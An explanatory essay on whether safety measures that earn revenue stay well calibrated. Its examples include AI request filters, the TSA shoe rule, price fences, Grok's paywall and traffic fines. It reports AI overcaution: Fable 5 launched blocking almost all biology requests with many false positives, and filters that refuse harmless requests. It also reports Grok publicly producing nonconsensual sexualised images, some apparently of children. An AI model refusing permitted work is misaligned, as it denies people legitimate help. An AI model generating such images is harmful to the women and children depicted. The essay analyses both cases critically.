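# Do safety measures that also earn money stay well calibrated over time?

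## What it means for a safeguard to earn money and to be well calibrated

Since June 2026 the AI company Anthropic has offered one model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, because a full answer could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon. A small set of vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which lifts some of these restrictions. Both versions cost the same, but the restrictions still sort Anthropic's customers into groups, which can be worth money to a seller.

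Many older safety measures also bring in revenue. Cities collect speeding fines, and a rule that protects patients may also protect the high price of a medicine. Over the years, the money may keep a useful protection in force or push it away from the level the danger warrants, and it may well do both.

A safeguard is a restriction, check or monitoring rule whose stated purpose is to prevent harm. This definition uses the stated purpose because outsiders can seldom tell whether the real one is different. A safeguard earns money when someone with a say over it takes in more revenue because it exists. That revenue need not be profit, since a fee may only cover the cost of the check that comes with it.

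Anyone who runs a safeguard has to decide how strict it is, what it covers and how long it lasts. One example is the American rule that made air passengers take off their shoes. In December 2001, a passenger named Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his sneakers on an American Airlines flight. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, introduced the shoe rule in 2006, citing a continuing threat, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025).

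The *threshold* is the level of estimated risk above which a safeguard acts. The TSA set it close to zero for shoes, requiring passengers to take them off even if they had aroused no suspicion. The *scope* is the set of uses, products and people that a safeguard covers or exempts. Children 12 and under and passengers 75 and over could keep their shoes on, according to AARP's *TSA Ends Nearly 20-Year Checkpoint Shoes-Off Mandate*. From 2013, anyone who had paid to join PreCheck, the TSA's faster screening lane, could also keep them on. *Persistence* is how long a safeguard stays in force, and whether its operator loosens or tightens it when the risk changes. The shoe rule lasted nineteen years, until July 2025.

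These settings are worth keeping separate because fixing one seldom fixes another. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which the UK AI Security Institute partly funded, argues that refusing requests by topic is too crude a policy for AI models. In cybersecurity, the same help can serve an attacker and a defender, so a ban on the topic stops both. Changing the threshold would not help the defender, because a topic ban applies regardless of how risky the request is. The paper proposes changing the scope instead, by judging each request on several dimensions relevant to the balance between attack and defence.

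### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless use that a safeguard blocks, and a false negative is a harmful use that it lets through. Unless the detection method improves, an operator can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

A scientific committee worked through the arithmetic for lie detectors in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research gave anyone reason to expect. With the test set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would fail it as well. With the test set to spare the loyal, only 39 of them would fail, and 8 of the 10 spies would pass. Here are the same error rates applied to 1,000 requests to an AI model, of which 10 are harmful:

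| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 8 | 2 |
| Harmful requests let through (false negatives) | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | 158 | 4 |
| Harmless requests let through | 832 | 986 |

Under the strict threshold, the filter blocks 166 requests, 158 of them harmless. This doesn't make it a bad filter. When harm is rare, most blocked requests are harmless because there are so many more harmless requests to begin with. The loose threshold sorts 988 requests correctly, compared with 840 for the strict one, but it misses most of the harmful requests. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a threshold is well set.

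Tests of real AI filters show the same trade-off. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) studied a filter that scores each prompt for harmfulness and found that stricter thresholds let fewer harmful prompts through but turned away more legitimate ones. On AdvBench, a common collection of harmful prompts, few prompts got an answer across a wide range of thresholds, but on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a more challenging collection, the share that got an answer rose substantially as the threshold loosened. A firm that tested only on AdvBench could easily conclude that its choice of threshold hardly mattered.

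The pattern also holds across models. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for biological risk, cites a comparison of 32 language models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But it also describes a training method, FalseReject, that can reduce wrongful refusals without a loss of safety. An operator can therefore reduce false positives either by loosening the threshold and accepting more false negatives, or by paying for better detection.

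### Calibration over time

A safeguard is *well calibrated* when making it slightly stricter would prevent as much harm as the benefit lost, and when its operator adjusts it as that balance changes.

In the table, going from the loose threshold to the strict one stops 6 more harmful requests and blocks 154 more harmless ones. As a rough guide, the strict threshold is worth using if stopping one harmful request is worth more than answering about 26 harmless ones (154 divided by 6). Stopping a request for a bomb recipe is surely worth that much, but stopping one for a rude limerick surely isn't.

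In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the harm done when one of them gets through, and *B* the benefit lost when the filter blocks a harmless one. A slightly stricter threshold catches an extra fraction *c* of the harmful requests and blocks an extra fraction *f* of the harmless ones. Tightening pays as long as

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

and the well-calibrated threshold is where the two sides are equal. Each further step of tightening usually catches less and blocks more, so there comes a point at which the next step no longer pays. Medical statisticians draw this as a curve of true positives against false positives and look for the place where the curve has the right slope, a method that the National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) sets out for screening tests.

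All the quantities in that formula change over time. Suppose one harmful request does as much damage as blocking 100 harmless ones. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, the strict threshold is better, because 100 is well above the break-even figure of 26. If the attackers then go elsewhere and only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the break-even figure rises to about 260, and the unchanged strict threshold becomes the worse choice. The same can happen if the harm gets smaller, the blocked uses become more valuable, or a better detector becomes available. Changes in the opposite direction can make a rule that was once strict enough too lenient.

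Anthropic's limits on biology requests to its public model are a recent example of a safeguard setting that changed. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and said it knew there would be many false positives. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had rewritten the rules used to train its classifier, the automated system that scores requests for risk, and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model. That is a large correction within two months, but it doesn't prove that the new setting is right, because the figure counts diverted requests and not any harm that the looser boundary may allow.

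Safeguards can also be loosened too far. When the TSA ended its shoes-off rule, Kristi Noem, then head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), credited better screening technology. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that government auditors later sent undercover testers through airport checkpoints and examined whether the rule had ended before the scanners were ready. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* reported that the auditors' classified report found the scanners could not screen shoes effectively. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* notes that the department disputes this. If the auditors are right, a rule that most travellers thought obsolete still provided some protection.

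A safeguard is well calibrated only if it takes into account the harms and benefits to everyone, including people who never deal with the operator. An operator left alone will tend to count only the harms and benefits to itself. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies the theory of detection thresholds to the regulation of AI and shows why this matters. If wrongly allowing a technology would do far more harm than wrongly stopping it, the regulator should stop it without waiting for scientific certainty. If the imbalance is large enough in the other direction, the regulator should allow it, and in between it should wait and monitor. When the public trusts the science so little that the evidence carries no weight, the decision depends only on the ratio of the two harms, and each interest group relies on its own estimate of that ratio. Revenue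 affects a threshold in a similar way, because it changes how much the party setting the threshold loses from each kind of error.

Some people reject this kind of balancing. The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, calls for precaution against threats to health or the environment and does not mention costs. It can be read as imposing a duty to prevent harm whatever the cost, which Kaivanto thinks its signatories intended. On that view, money that influences a rule is a problem only if it loosens the rule, not if it makes it stricter.

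A more practical objection comes from Kaivanto, who argues that general-purpose AI models have too many uses for anyone to identify the costs of error credibly. That seems right. An outsider can rarely tell whether a given threshold is correct, but can more easily see whether it moves, and in which direction, after the risk has plainly changed. Persistence is therefore the most useful of the settings to watch.

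### Four ways money attaches

An operator can make money by *selling exemptions*, which means imposing a restriction on everybody and letting some people pay to avoid it. The TSA charges $85 for five years of PreCheck, whose members keep their shoes and belts on and leave their laptops in their bags. Most people willing to buy an exemption will be false positives, harmless people whom the rule catches anyway. With the numbers in the table, a strict filter creates 158 of these potential customers and a loose one creates 4.

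Some companies sell the protection itself. A home-alarm company, for example, charges households a monthly fee to watch for burglars. The fee gives it a strong reason to keep the alarm working, but the company also gains when people think burglary is more common than it is.

*Keeping out rivals.* A safeguard that keeps out rivals earns money indirectly, through higher prices or more sales for the remaining firms. In North Carolina, people without a dental licence were whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained, and the state's dental board sent the unlicensed providers letters ordering them to stop, according to The Source on Healthcare's *The FTC is on a Roll with its Second Appellate Victory*. The law required six of the board's eight members to be practising dentists, according to DePaul College of Law's *Case Brief N C State Bd Of Dental Examrs v FTC*.

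Some safeguards earn money by charging more for risky conduct. A car insurer, for example, raises a driver's premium after a crash. If the surcharge matches the expected extra harm, it achieves much of what a good threshold would, because drivers can weigh the risk against what the journey is worth to them. But the seller's income falls when people behave more safely, which is an awkward feature for a safety measure.

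Actual fees don't always fit just one of these descriptions. AllEars' *3 important rules to know about TSA PreCheck for 2026* (2026) reports that since February 2026, a passenger who arrives at a US airport without acceptable identification has had to pay about $45 for an identity check before flying. The fee could be seen as a charge for riskier conduct or as a sold exemption from the rule about documents. If the check establishes who the passenger is as reliably as a passport would, the fee pays for a replacement safeguard. Otherwise, the passenger is paying to bypass the safeguard.

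Most safeguards earn no money. Lie-detector screening at the US Department of Energy's laboratories brings in nothing, and the National Research Council's list of its drawbacks includes the money spent, the loss of skilled people and a false sense of security that can lead an agency to relax its other checks. The only financial pressure on such a safeguard is to loosen, narrow or drop it, because that saves money for whoever pays for it, and the people it protects have to push back. When a safeguard earns money, somebody has a financial reason to defend it, and possibly to defend more of it than the danger warrants.

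### Motive and effect

People arguing about profitable safeguards tend to confuse why a restriction was imposed with how the revenue affects it afterwards. The original reason for a restriction doesn't necessarily determine what the revenue later does to it.

The argument in the teeth-whitening case was largely about motive. The board maintained that it was protecting consumers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against it six to three, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the Federal Trade Commission had been right to see a financial interest as well, as Fox Business' *Supreme Court raps dental regulators over efforts to limit competition in teeth-whitening* reported. Even if the dentists cared only about their income, amateurs using bleach might still damage people's gums, and some restriction on them might still be a good idea. A bad motive is a reason to look harder at a rule, but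 it doesn't show where the threshold should be.

The shoe rule is the opposite case. The TSA imposed it in 2006 and began selling a way out of it only in 2013, so the fee was probably not the motive. The fee could still have had an effect, by giving the agency a reason to keep the rule unpleasant for everyone else. For judging a safeguard over time, whether revenue affects it is a more useful question than whether revenue motivated it. The effect is also easier to investigate, because motives are mixed and people have good reason to misreport them. An effect should leave evidence, such as a threshold that tightens when income is at stake or a rule that remains after its risk has gone.

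The shoe rule provides only weak evidence on that test. The TSA dropped it for everyone while PreCheck was still on sale, although the rule had lasted twelve years alongside that paid exemption, which might look suspicious. The agency had little to lose by dropping it. The TSA says the fee covers the operational costs of the background check, and members still got shorter queues. In early figures from AARP's *Is TSA PreCheck worth it*, monthly enrolment was only about 5,000 below its usual 255,000. A harder test would need a restriction that brings in a large profit, which the agency would lose by removing it.

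## When a safety restriction is also a price boundary

People pay for PreCheck because the ordinary queue is slower and more awkward. The French engineer Jules Dupuit described the same pattern on the railways in 1849. Some companies ran third-class carriages with bare wooden benches and no roof, although a roof would have cost only a few thousand francs. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) quotes Dupuit's explanation that the company wanted to stop passengers who could pay for second class from travelling in third, so it made the poor uncomfortable in order "to frighten the rich".

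Diemer (2011), in *La différenciation des prix chez Walras*, gives the figures Dupuit worked with. If a railway charges everyone 6, it carries 26 passengers and makes a profit of 104, after costs of 2 per passenger. If it can get 20 of them to pay 7 while the other 6 still pay 6, its profit rises by about a fifth, to 124, with the same passengers and the same costs.

But nobody volunteers to pay 7. Dupuit considered several ways round this for a toll bridge. The owner could charge less to people wearing a workman's cap and smock, or only in the morning and evening, when the workshops opened and closed. The first method needs a toll-keeper to judge each customer. With the second, customers sort themselves by when they cross. The missing roof also gets customers to sort themselves.

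Economists use the term *price fence* for a condition like this, which sorts buyers by what they will pay and doesn't reflect a difference in cost. Airlines, for example, used to reserve cheap fares for travellers who stayed away over a Saturday night. Holidaymakers usually did so anyway, but business travellers wanted to be home for the weekend and paid the full fare. McAfee (2007) points out in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that the rule didn't move anyone to quieter days, so it wasn't a way of filling empty seats.

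Dupuit approved of charging different prices. He argued that if a bookseller had printed only a 30-franc edition of a book, everyone who read the 20-, 10- and 6-franc editions would have gone without it. Whether a worse version helps or harms buyers depends on what the seller would have offered them otherwise.

### Damaged goods

A *damaged good* is a version of a product that the seller has deliberately made worse, without reducing its cost, so that the better version can sell for more. The name comes from Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996), which collected examples from industry. One was IBM's LaserPrinter E, a cheaper model that printed 5 pages a minute instead of the standard model's 10. According to Varian, the two machines were the same except for a chip that made the cheaper one pause. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) credits *PC Magazine* with the discovery.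 Varian also notes in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* that the low-end version can cost more to produce because making a product worse can add expense.

Another of their examples was Intel's 486 processor. According to Tredennick (1991), Intel was then selling three parts built on essentially the same piece of silicon. The full 486DX cost $588. The 486SX cost $258 and had its floating-point unit, which does fast arithmetic with decimals, switched off. A customer who later wanted that unit could buy an upgrade, the 487SX, for $799. The 486SX and the upgrade together cost $1,057, for roughly what the DX provided at $588.

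Damaging a product isn't always profitable. Suppose a software firm has 40 professional customers and 60 hobbyists, and extra copies cost nothing to make. A professional would pay up to $100 for the full program and a hobbyist up to $30. If the firm sells only one version, it earns the most by charging $100. At that price the hobbyists don't buy the program, but the professionals bring in $4,000, compared with $3,000 from selling to everyone at $30.

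Now the firm makes a second version without some features that mainly professionals use. This version is worth $25 to a hobbyist and $35 to a professional, and the firm can sell it to hobbyists for $25. A professional could also buy it at that price and come out $10 ahead, so the full program must leave professionals at least $10 ahead too, which limits its price to $90. The firm takes in 40 × $90 from the professionals and 60 × $25 from the hobbyists, or $5,100.

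The firm earns $1,100 more than before. Each professional saves $10, and the hobbyists pay exactly what the program is worth to them, so they are no worse off. If the firm cut both prices by $1, it would still earn $1,000 more than before, and every buyer would gain. The table compares this case with two variations.

| What a hobbyist would pay for the full program | What the damage does | Revenue from the best single version | Revenue from two versions | Effect on buyers |
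|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Cuts its value to $35 for professionals and $25 for hobbyists | $4,000 | $5,100 | Professionals save $10 each, hobbyists are no worse off |
| $30 | Halves its value for everyone | $4,000 | $3,500 | None, because the firm doesn't offer the second version |
| $45 | Cuts its value to $35 for professionals and $25 for hobbyists | $4,500 | $5,100 | Professionals pay $45 more each, hobbyists get a worse program |

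In the second row the damage is too even. The cut-down program is worth only $15 to a hobbyist but still $50 to a professional, so the firm would have to drop the full price to $65 to keep the professionals from switching. McAfee proved the general condition. Let *v* be what a buyer would pay for the full product, λ(*v*) what the same buyer would pay for the damaged one, and *c* the cost of making either. Selling both raises profit if

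(λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)

falls as *v* rises, around the price the firm would charge for a single version. With no cost per copy, this means that the damage must destroy a larger share of the value for the keenest buyers. In the first row professionals lose 65% of the value and hobbyists about 17%.

The third row has the same two versions at the same prices as the first, but hobbyists now like the full program enough that, without the damaged version, the firm would sell the full program to everyone at $45. Introducing the damaged version earns the firm another $600 and costs the professionals a total of $1,800. The hobbyists lose features that the firm could have left in at no cost.

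Deneckere and McAfee showed that a damaged good can leave the seller and all its buyers better off. Varian adds that this happens easily when there are two distinct groups of buyers and the poorer one would otherwise get nothing, but that the conditions are much stricter when there are many kinds of buyer. Hahn found that sellers are more likely to damage durable goods, and that society is less likely to benefit when they do.

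The same comparison applies to a restriction that a firm describes as a safety measure. If the firm would otherwise withhold a dangerous product from the public, releasing a restricted version is like the first row, and people gain access they wouldn't have had. If it would otherwise sell the full product to everyone, the restriction is like the third row, and the harm it prevents has to make up for what buyers lose. Outsiders usually have to guess which case applies, because they never see the product line the firm decided against.

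McAfee also worked out that the ideal damaged version for the seller gives low-paying customers everything they want and high-paying customers as little as possible beyond that. A filter that allows everyday requests and blocks specialist work comes close to this, even if its builders were thinking only about danger.

### A test for a price fence

*Pay for Fable, Get Opus*, a 2026 essay by the AI model Claude Fable 5 about its maker's pricing, proposes a test with three conditions. First, quality or access must differ, so that some customers get a worse product or are shut out of part of it. Second, prices must differ in a way that costs don't explain. Third, buyers must sort themselves, by what they choose or by how they use the product. An AI model's essay carries no special authority, but the test follows from the economics above.

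The essay's example of a failed fence is Windows N, the version of Windows without Media Player that the European Union forced Microsoft to offer. It cost the same as the full version, so almost nobody bought it. The AI tiers of 2026 are also a doubtful case, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same price.

Many price differences reflect differences in cost. According to the essay, Anthropic charges half price for jobs that can wait because it can run them when its computers would otherwise be idle. A customer in a hurry pays more because the service costs more to provide. Such price differences don't give the seller a reason to make the cheaper service worse than it needs to be.

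Cost is often the hardest of the conditions to check from outside. *OS/2 Museum's Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* finds that the timing doesn't fit the long-standing explanation that Intel sold the 486SX to salvage chips with a faulty floating-point unit. If that explanation were right, the chip's low price would reflect its cost. But the full chip was shipping in volume by late 1989, when faults should have been most common, and Intel didn't introduce the cheaper one until mid-1991.

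McAfee tested FedEx after several consultants told him that it held back parcels sent by its cheaper two-day service. In March 2006 he sent two parcels from Pasadena to each of four places, one by next-day service and one by two-day. The two-day parcel to the nearest address arrived a day early. The other three sat in a Los Angeles depot for a day and then travelled as fast as the next-day ones. McAfee called the results mixed, but for those three parcels the slower service doesn't seem to have used a cheaper means of transport.

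Sometimes a seller shows what a restriction was for by lifting it. Tesla sold a car with a 75 kWh battery that software limited to 60 kWh. When people in Florida had to evacuate in 2017, Tesla gave owners of those cars the full capacity, as the University of Groningen recounts. Hardware costs couldn't have explained the limit, since Tesla could remove it remotely. The limit also had no safety purpose, and Tesla lifted it because people were in danger.

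A restriction that nobody can pay to escape, like the airport shoe rule before PreCheck, isn't a price fence. But that kind of restriction can still earn someone money in other ways, such as by keeping out rivals, as the North Carolina dentists did. A restriction that fails this test may therefore still be commercially influenced.

Buyers can also sort themselves only in part. A student discount requires the seller to check who the buyer is, while the Saturday-night rule left the choice to the passenger. A vetted tier for trusted customers combines the two, because customers decide whether to apply and the seller decides whom to admit. The more discretion the seller keeps, the less anyone can infer about buyers' willingness to pay from who ends up in the tier.

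### Grok's paywall

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Around the start of 2026, users began replying to photographs of women on X and asking Grok to undress them. Grok posted the results publicly, and some appeared to show children. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracked Grok's posts for 24 hours, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

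On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. The next day Grok began answering image requests in replies with a notice that only paying subscribers could use the feature, and the line "You can subscribe to unlock these features." *404 Media's Masterful Gambit* reported that a subscription cost $8 a month. Everyone on X could still see the images that subscribers made.

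404 Media called the paywall "pretty leaky". Free users could still edit a picture with the button that X places on images, or use Grok's separate app and website.

The British prime minister's spokesperson called the change insulting to victims and said it merely turned a feature for making unlawful images into a "premium service". Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a target of the images, called the change a money grab.

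The counterargument is that payment makes people traceable. A subscriber has a card on file, so the police can find him more easily, and someone who knows that may behave better. The same request would then carry less risk when it came from a subscriber, which would justify treating subscribers differently.

Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, didn't find this convincing. He told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing someone helps only after the image exists. St. Clair said that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. That is one person's report, but it suggests that having paid didn't deter them.

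X's paywall meets the conditions for a price fence fairly well. Free users lost a feature that subscribers kept, and anyone willing to pay could get it back. Cost might explain part of the price, because generating images takes a lot of computing power. But X kept giving free users the same images by other routes, so the paywall seems poorly suited to either saving money or preventing harm.

On 12 January the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation. Two days later X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for subscribers. It also said it would block such images of real people in countries where they are illegal. X kept the paywall as an extra layer and continued to defend it with the argument about accountability.

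The new rule restricted images based on what they showed, and it applied to paying users too. X had first limited who could make the images, then limited what Grok would make. Only the second change addressed the harm directly, and it left gaps. Journalists who tried Grok's separate app that week could still produce sexualised images of real women from ordinary photographs.

### Twitter's paid login codes

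Three years earlier the same company, then still called Twitter, had put a security feature behind its subscription. The feature was two-factor authentication by text message, in which a user logs in with a password and a code sent to their phone. In February 2023 Twitter announced that from 20 March only subscribers to Twitter Blue, which cost $8 a month, could use it. Other users could switch to an authenticator app or a physical security key, both of which stayed free, but anyone who did neither would have only a password protecting their account.

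Twitter's stated reason was that criminals were abusing codes sent by text message. These codes are a weak form of protection because a criminal can persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card and then receive the codes.

Critics replied that if text codes were dangerous, Twitter should have withdrawn them from everyone rather than charge for what it described as the weaker protection. They also worried about users who would lose text codes and never install an app. Those users may well have been safer with weak protection than with none. Twitter's figures for the second half of 2021 showed that only 2.6% of active accounts used any two-factor authentication, and about three-quarters of those used text messages.

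Musk gave another explanation that better explains the exemption. He said that phone companies were costing Twitter $60 million a year in fake login texts. In this kind of fraud, someone creates many accounts and has login codes sent to phone numbers that earn a fee for each message. A fraudster who has to pay $8 a month for every account will probably stop, and a genuine subscriber's codes are a small expense by comparison. The paywall was a sensible way to protect Twitter from this fraud, but it didn't protect subscribers whose phone numbers had been stolen.

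Twitter's change passes the test less clearly than the Grok paywall. Paying users had access that others didn't, and users sorted themselves by how much they valued the convenience of texted codes. But texted codes cost the sender money and app codes don't, so part of the price difference reflected cost. The $8 also bought other features, so it's impossible to tell how much anyone paid for the codes. Charging for security wasn't unusual at the time, either. Microsoft sold detailed security logs to business customers as an extra.

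### Why a real danger can make a good fence

A restriction can pass the test and still have a good safety reason, because the test measures only how the restriction divides buyers. Two firms could impose the same restriction, one to prevent attacks and the other to raise prices, and an outsider would see the same products at the same prices. Likewise, nobody could settle the argument about the 486SX by looking at the chip's price. People had to look at the dates of the product launches to find a reason to doubt the innocent explanation.

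One reason to expect safety restrictions to coincide with price boundaries is that the capabilities that could do the most damage are often the ones professionals value most. A tool that finds software flaws is useful both to criminals and to the banks they target, and banks have large budgets. *Pay for Fable, Get Opus* points out that organisations able to pass vetting for powerful AI tools also tend to be able to sign large contracts. So even a firm that cared only about safety would end up selling its riskier capabilities to its richest customers.

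Whether paying changes the risk can help separate the explanations. Paying did change it for Twitter's texts, at least for fraud, because the fee made the abuse unprofitable. There is little evidence that it did for Grok, and a subscriber's fake nude harms the woman in it just as much as a free user's. The exemption for subscribers is therefore hard to defend on safety grounds and may be commercial, even though the danger is real. Restricting everyone else may still have done some good by making the images more trouble to produce.

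## How revenue moves the threshold: a model, traffic fines and scam advertisements

A firm can impose a restriction partly for the money and still set it at a sensible level. Whether it does depends on how much it earns from the restriction and how much of the harm falls on other people. The model below shows how these two factors interact. Its numbers are made up and don't describe any real company.

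Suppose an AI company has to decide whether to answer a request. As before, *B* is the benefit of answering a harmless request and *H* is the harm from answering a harmful one, but *p* is now the classifier's estimate of the chance that this particular request is harmful. Society does better if the company blocks the request when the expected harm, *p* × *H*, is larger than the expected benefit, (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is when

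*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 9, the threshold is 0.10, so the company should block any request with more than a one-in-ten chance of harm.

But the company doesn't receive the whole benefit or suffer the whole harm. It keeps a share *b* of the benefit, through what customers pay, and bears a share *h* of the harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation. It may also earn an amount *r* each time it blocks a request, perhaps because some of the customers it turns away upgrade to a less restricted version. Blocking is then the more profitable choice when

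*p* > (*bB* − *r*) / (*bB* + *hH*)

Suppose the company keeps half of the benefit and bears a twentieth of the harm. If blocking earns it nothing, its threshold is 0.5 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53, so it will answer a request that is as likely as not to be harmful. If each block earns it 0.4, the threshold falls to about 0.105, which is almost exactly right for society. The company gives harm no more weight than before, but its income from blocking happens to offset the effect of the harm it ignores.

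Revenue of (*b* − *h*) × *BH* / (*B* + *H*), or 0.405 in this example, would cancel it exactly. That amount depends on *H*, so revenue that produces the right threshold today will no longer do so when the danger changes.

| Harm from a harmful use (*H*) | Best threshold for society | Company's threshold if blocking earns nothing | Company's threshold if each block earns 0.4 | Revenue per block that would give the best threshold |
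|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.446 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.105 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

Suppose the requests are for help in exploiting a software flaw, and engineers then fix the flaw everywhere. *H* falls to 0 and society's threshold rises to 1, so the company should stop blocking altogether. A company that earned nothing from blocking would stop, but one that earns 0.4 per block raises its threshold only to 0.2 and keeps turning away customers whose requests can no longer hurt anyone. If the danger grows instead, the company that earns money from blocking becomes too lenient, though it stays much closer to the right threshold than a company without that revenue.

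The threshold falls further as revenue per block rises. At 0.5 per block, it reaches zero and the company blocks everything. In practice, competition would probably stop the fall well before that point, because customers who were repeatedly refused would go elsewhere. The model leaves out this effect by treating *r* as fixed.

### When the money comes from allowing the use

A website that sells advertising is in the opposite position. It earns a fee for each advertisement it runs, whether the advertiser is honest or not, and gives up the fee when it blocks one. If *m* is the fee, the website's threshold is

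(*bB* + *m*) / (*bB* + *hH*)

With the original numbers and a fee of 0.4, this comes to about 0.95, so the website would need to be about 95% sure of harm before acting, although society would want it to act at 10% certainty. With a fee of 0.45 or more, it would never act.

If the website bore half of the harm instead of a twentieth and still earned the same fee, its threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.18.

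### Who gets a speeding ticket

Researchers can use traffic policing to test whether revenue makes an enforcer stricter. In Massachusetts, a police officer who stops a speeding driver can issue either a fine or a warning. The town keeps half the money from speeding fines. Its largest source of income is property tax, which state law has capped since 1980, and it can exceed the cap only by winning a referendum.

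Makowsky and Stratmann (2007), in *Political Economy at Any Speed*, examined speeding stops in 350 Massachusetts municipalities during April and May 2001. Police fined 46% of the drivers they stopped, and the average fine was $122. Drivers from out of town had a 51% chance of a fine, compared with 30% for local drivers.

The researchers then compared towns in different financial positions, allowing for each driver's speed, age, sex and race. In towns where voters had rejected a tax increase, the chance of a fine was about 28 percentage points higher. Drivers from out of town accounted for this difference. Fines were also more common in towns with less valuable property to tax.

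Makowsky and Stratmann suggest that the pressure reached the officers through their superiors. An elected board appoints the police chief and can remove him, and the chief evaluates the officers. The officers didn't collect the money themselves, as a traffic-camera contractor working on commission might. They fined visitors more often, and the data supported two explanations. Visitors can't vote the board out, and they live farther from the court where they could contest a ticket.

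State troopers patrol the same towns but work for the state, so a town's budget shouldn't matter to them. They responded less to failed referendums than local officers did, although the difference was statistically weak in some versions of the analysis. The comparison makes it less likely that people simply drove worse in towns that were short of money, because the troopers should then have fined more of them too.

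The study covers only two months, and towns that vote down tax increases may differ from other towns in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The figures come from the working paper, not the journal version published in 2009. But safety concerns don't easily explain why a failed tax vote would lead to more fines for visitors and not for residents driving at the same speed.

### Whether the extra tickets prevented crashes

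A ticket written to raise money may still slow a driver down. In a second study, *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2008), Makowsky and Stratmann followed 338 Massachusetts towns for 21 months, from April 2001 to January 2003. The average town had 83 tickets and 37 crashes a month.

Comparing towns with each other is misleading because police write more tickets where people drive dangerously. In that comparison, towns with more tickets had more crashes. When the researchers compared each town with itself over time, 100 extra tickets were associated with about 5.5 fewer crashes. This probably understates the effect, since police may write more tickets in months when driving gets worse.

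The researchers therefore looked for changes in ticketing that were unrelated to driving. They used the tax referendums, assuming that a budget shortfall changes how many tickets the police write but does not otherwise affect crashes. They estimated that 100 extra tickets prevented about 14 crashes and 6 injuries, and that doubling the number of tickets in the average town would prevent about 12 of its 37 monthly crashes. Tickets to drivers under 30 had a larger effect. The results for deaths were inconclusive.

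At the average speeding fine of $122, 100 tickets would cost drivers about $12,200, or roughly $850 for each crash prevented. Every recorded crash involved an injury, a death or more than $1,000 of damage, so the extra tickets look like good value, even without counting the town's revenue from them. This rough comparison leaves out higher insurance premiums and the time people lose in court, but it suggests that Massachusetts police had been too lenient before they had a financial reason to be stricter. In the model, *r* moved them closer to the right threshold.

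However, the link between budgets and tickets was less straightforward than this argument requires. Only 18 of the towns had a failed referendum, and failure alone had no clear effect on ticketing. Ticketing depended instead on how much money the town had asked for. When a referendum passed, tickets fell unless the request was larger than about $750,000. The method also assumes that the shortfall affected crashes only through ticketing, and not, for example, through lower spending on road repairs. The researchers controlled for road maintenance spending but may not have captured all of it.

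### Later evidence from Canada, Indiana and North Carolina

Harvey's *Fiscal Incentives in Law Enforcement* (2020) argued that no earlier study had convincingly shown that money changes policing. A struggling local economy might change how people drive as well as what the police do. Ticket counts can also mislead, because drivers who notice more police may slow down, so the police could work much harder and still write the same number of tickets.

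Harvey found a better test in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. From 1999 the province paid for and directed traffic policing in 119 small towns. The province kept all the fine revenue from towns with fewer than 500 people in the 1996 census, but only a quarter of it from towns with 500 or more. A town of 490 people and a town of 510 should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference at the 500-person cutoff probably comes from the difference in revenue share.

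Between 1999 and 2016, the towns just above the line had about 76% more accidents for their population than those just below it, or roughly three extra accidents a year on top of four. There had been no such gap between 1995 and 1998, before the rule took effect. The number of traffic stops did not clearly differ, which is consistent with drivers slowing down where the police were most active. An officer told Harvey that patrols had to record whether an offence took place inside a town's boundaries because that record was used to tell where the money goes.

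The result supports the Massachusetts finding that policing for revenue can make roads safer, though it is based on only about thirty towns near the line. But Harvey sees it as evidence of distortion, because the police seem to have neglected the towns that brought in less money. If the money led to more policing overall, the smaller towns gained and nobody lost, but if it only moved officers around, the smaller towns became safer while the larger ones became less safe. Harvey had no direct measure of police effort, so the study can't show which happened.

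Some of the extra strictness had little to do with safety. In the towns where the province kept all the money, drivers had about 14 fewer days to pay a fine, and the share who paid late rose from 3% to 6%. A shorter deadline brings in money sooner and leads to more late fees, but it's hard to see how it would prevent crashes.

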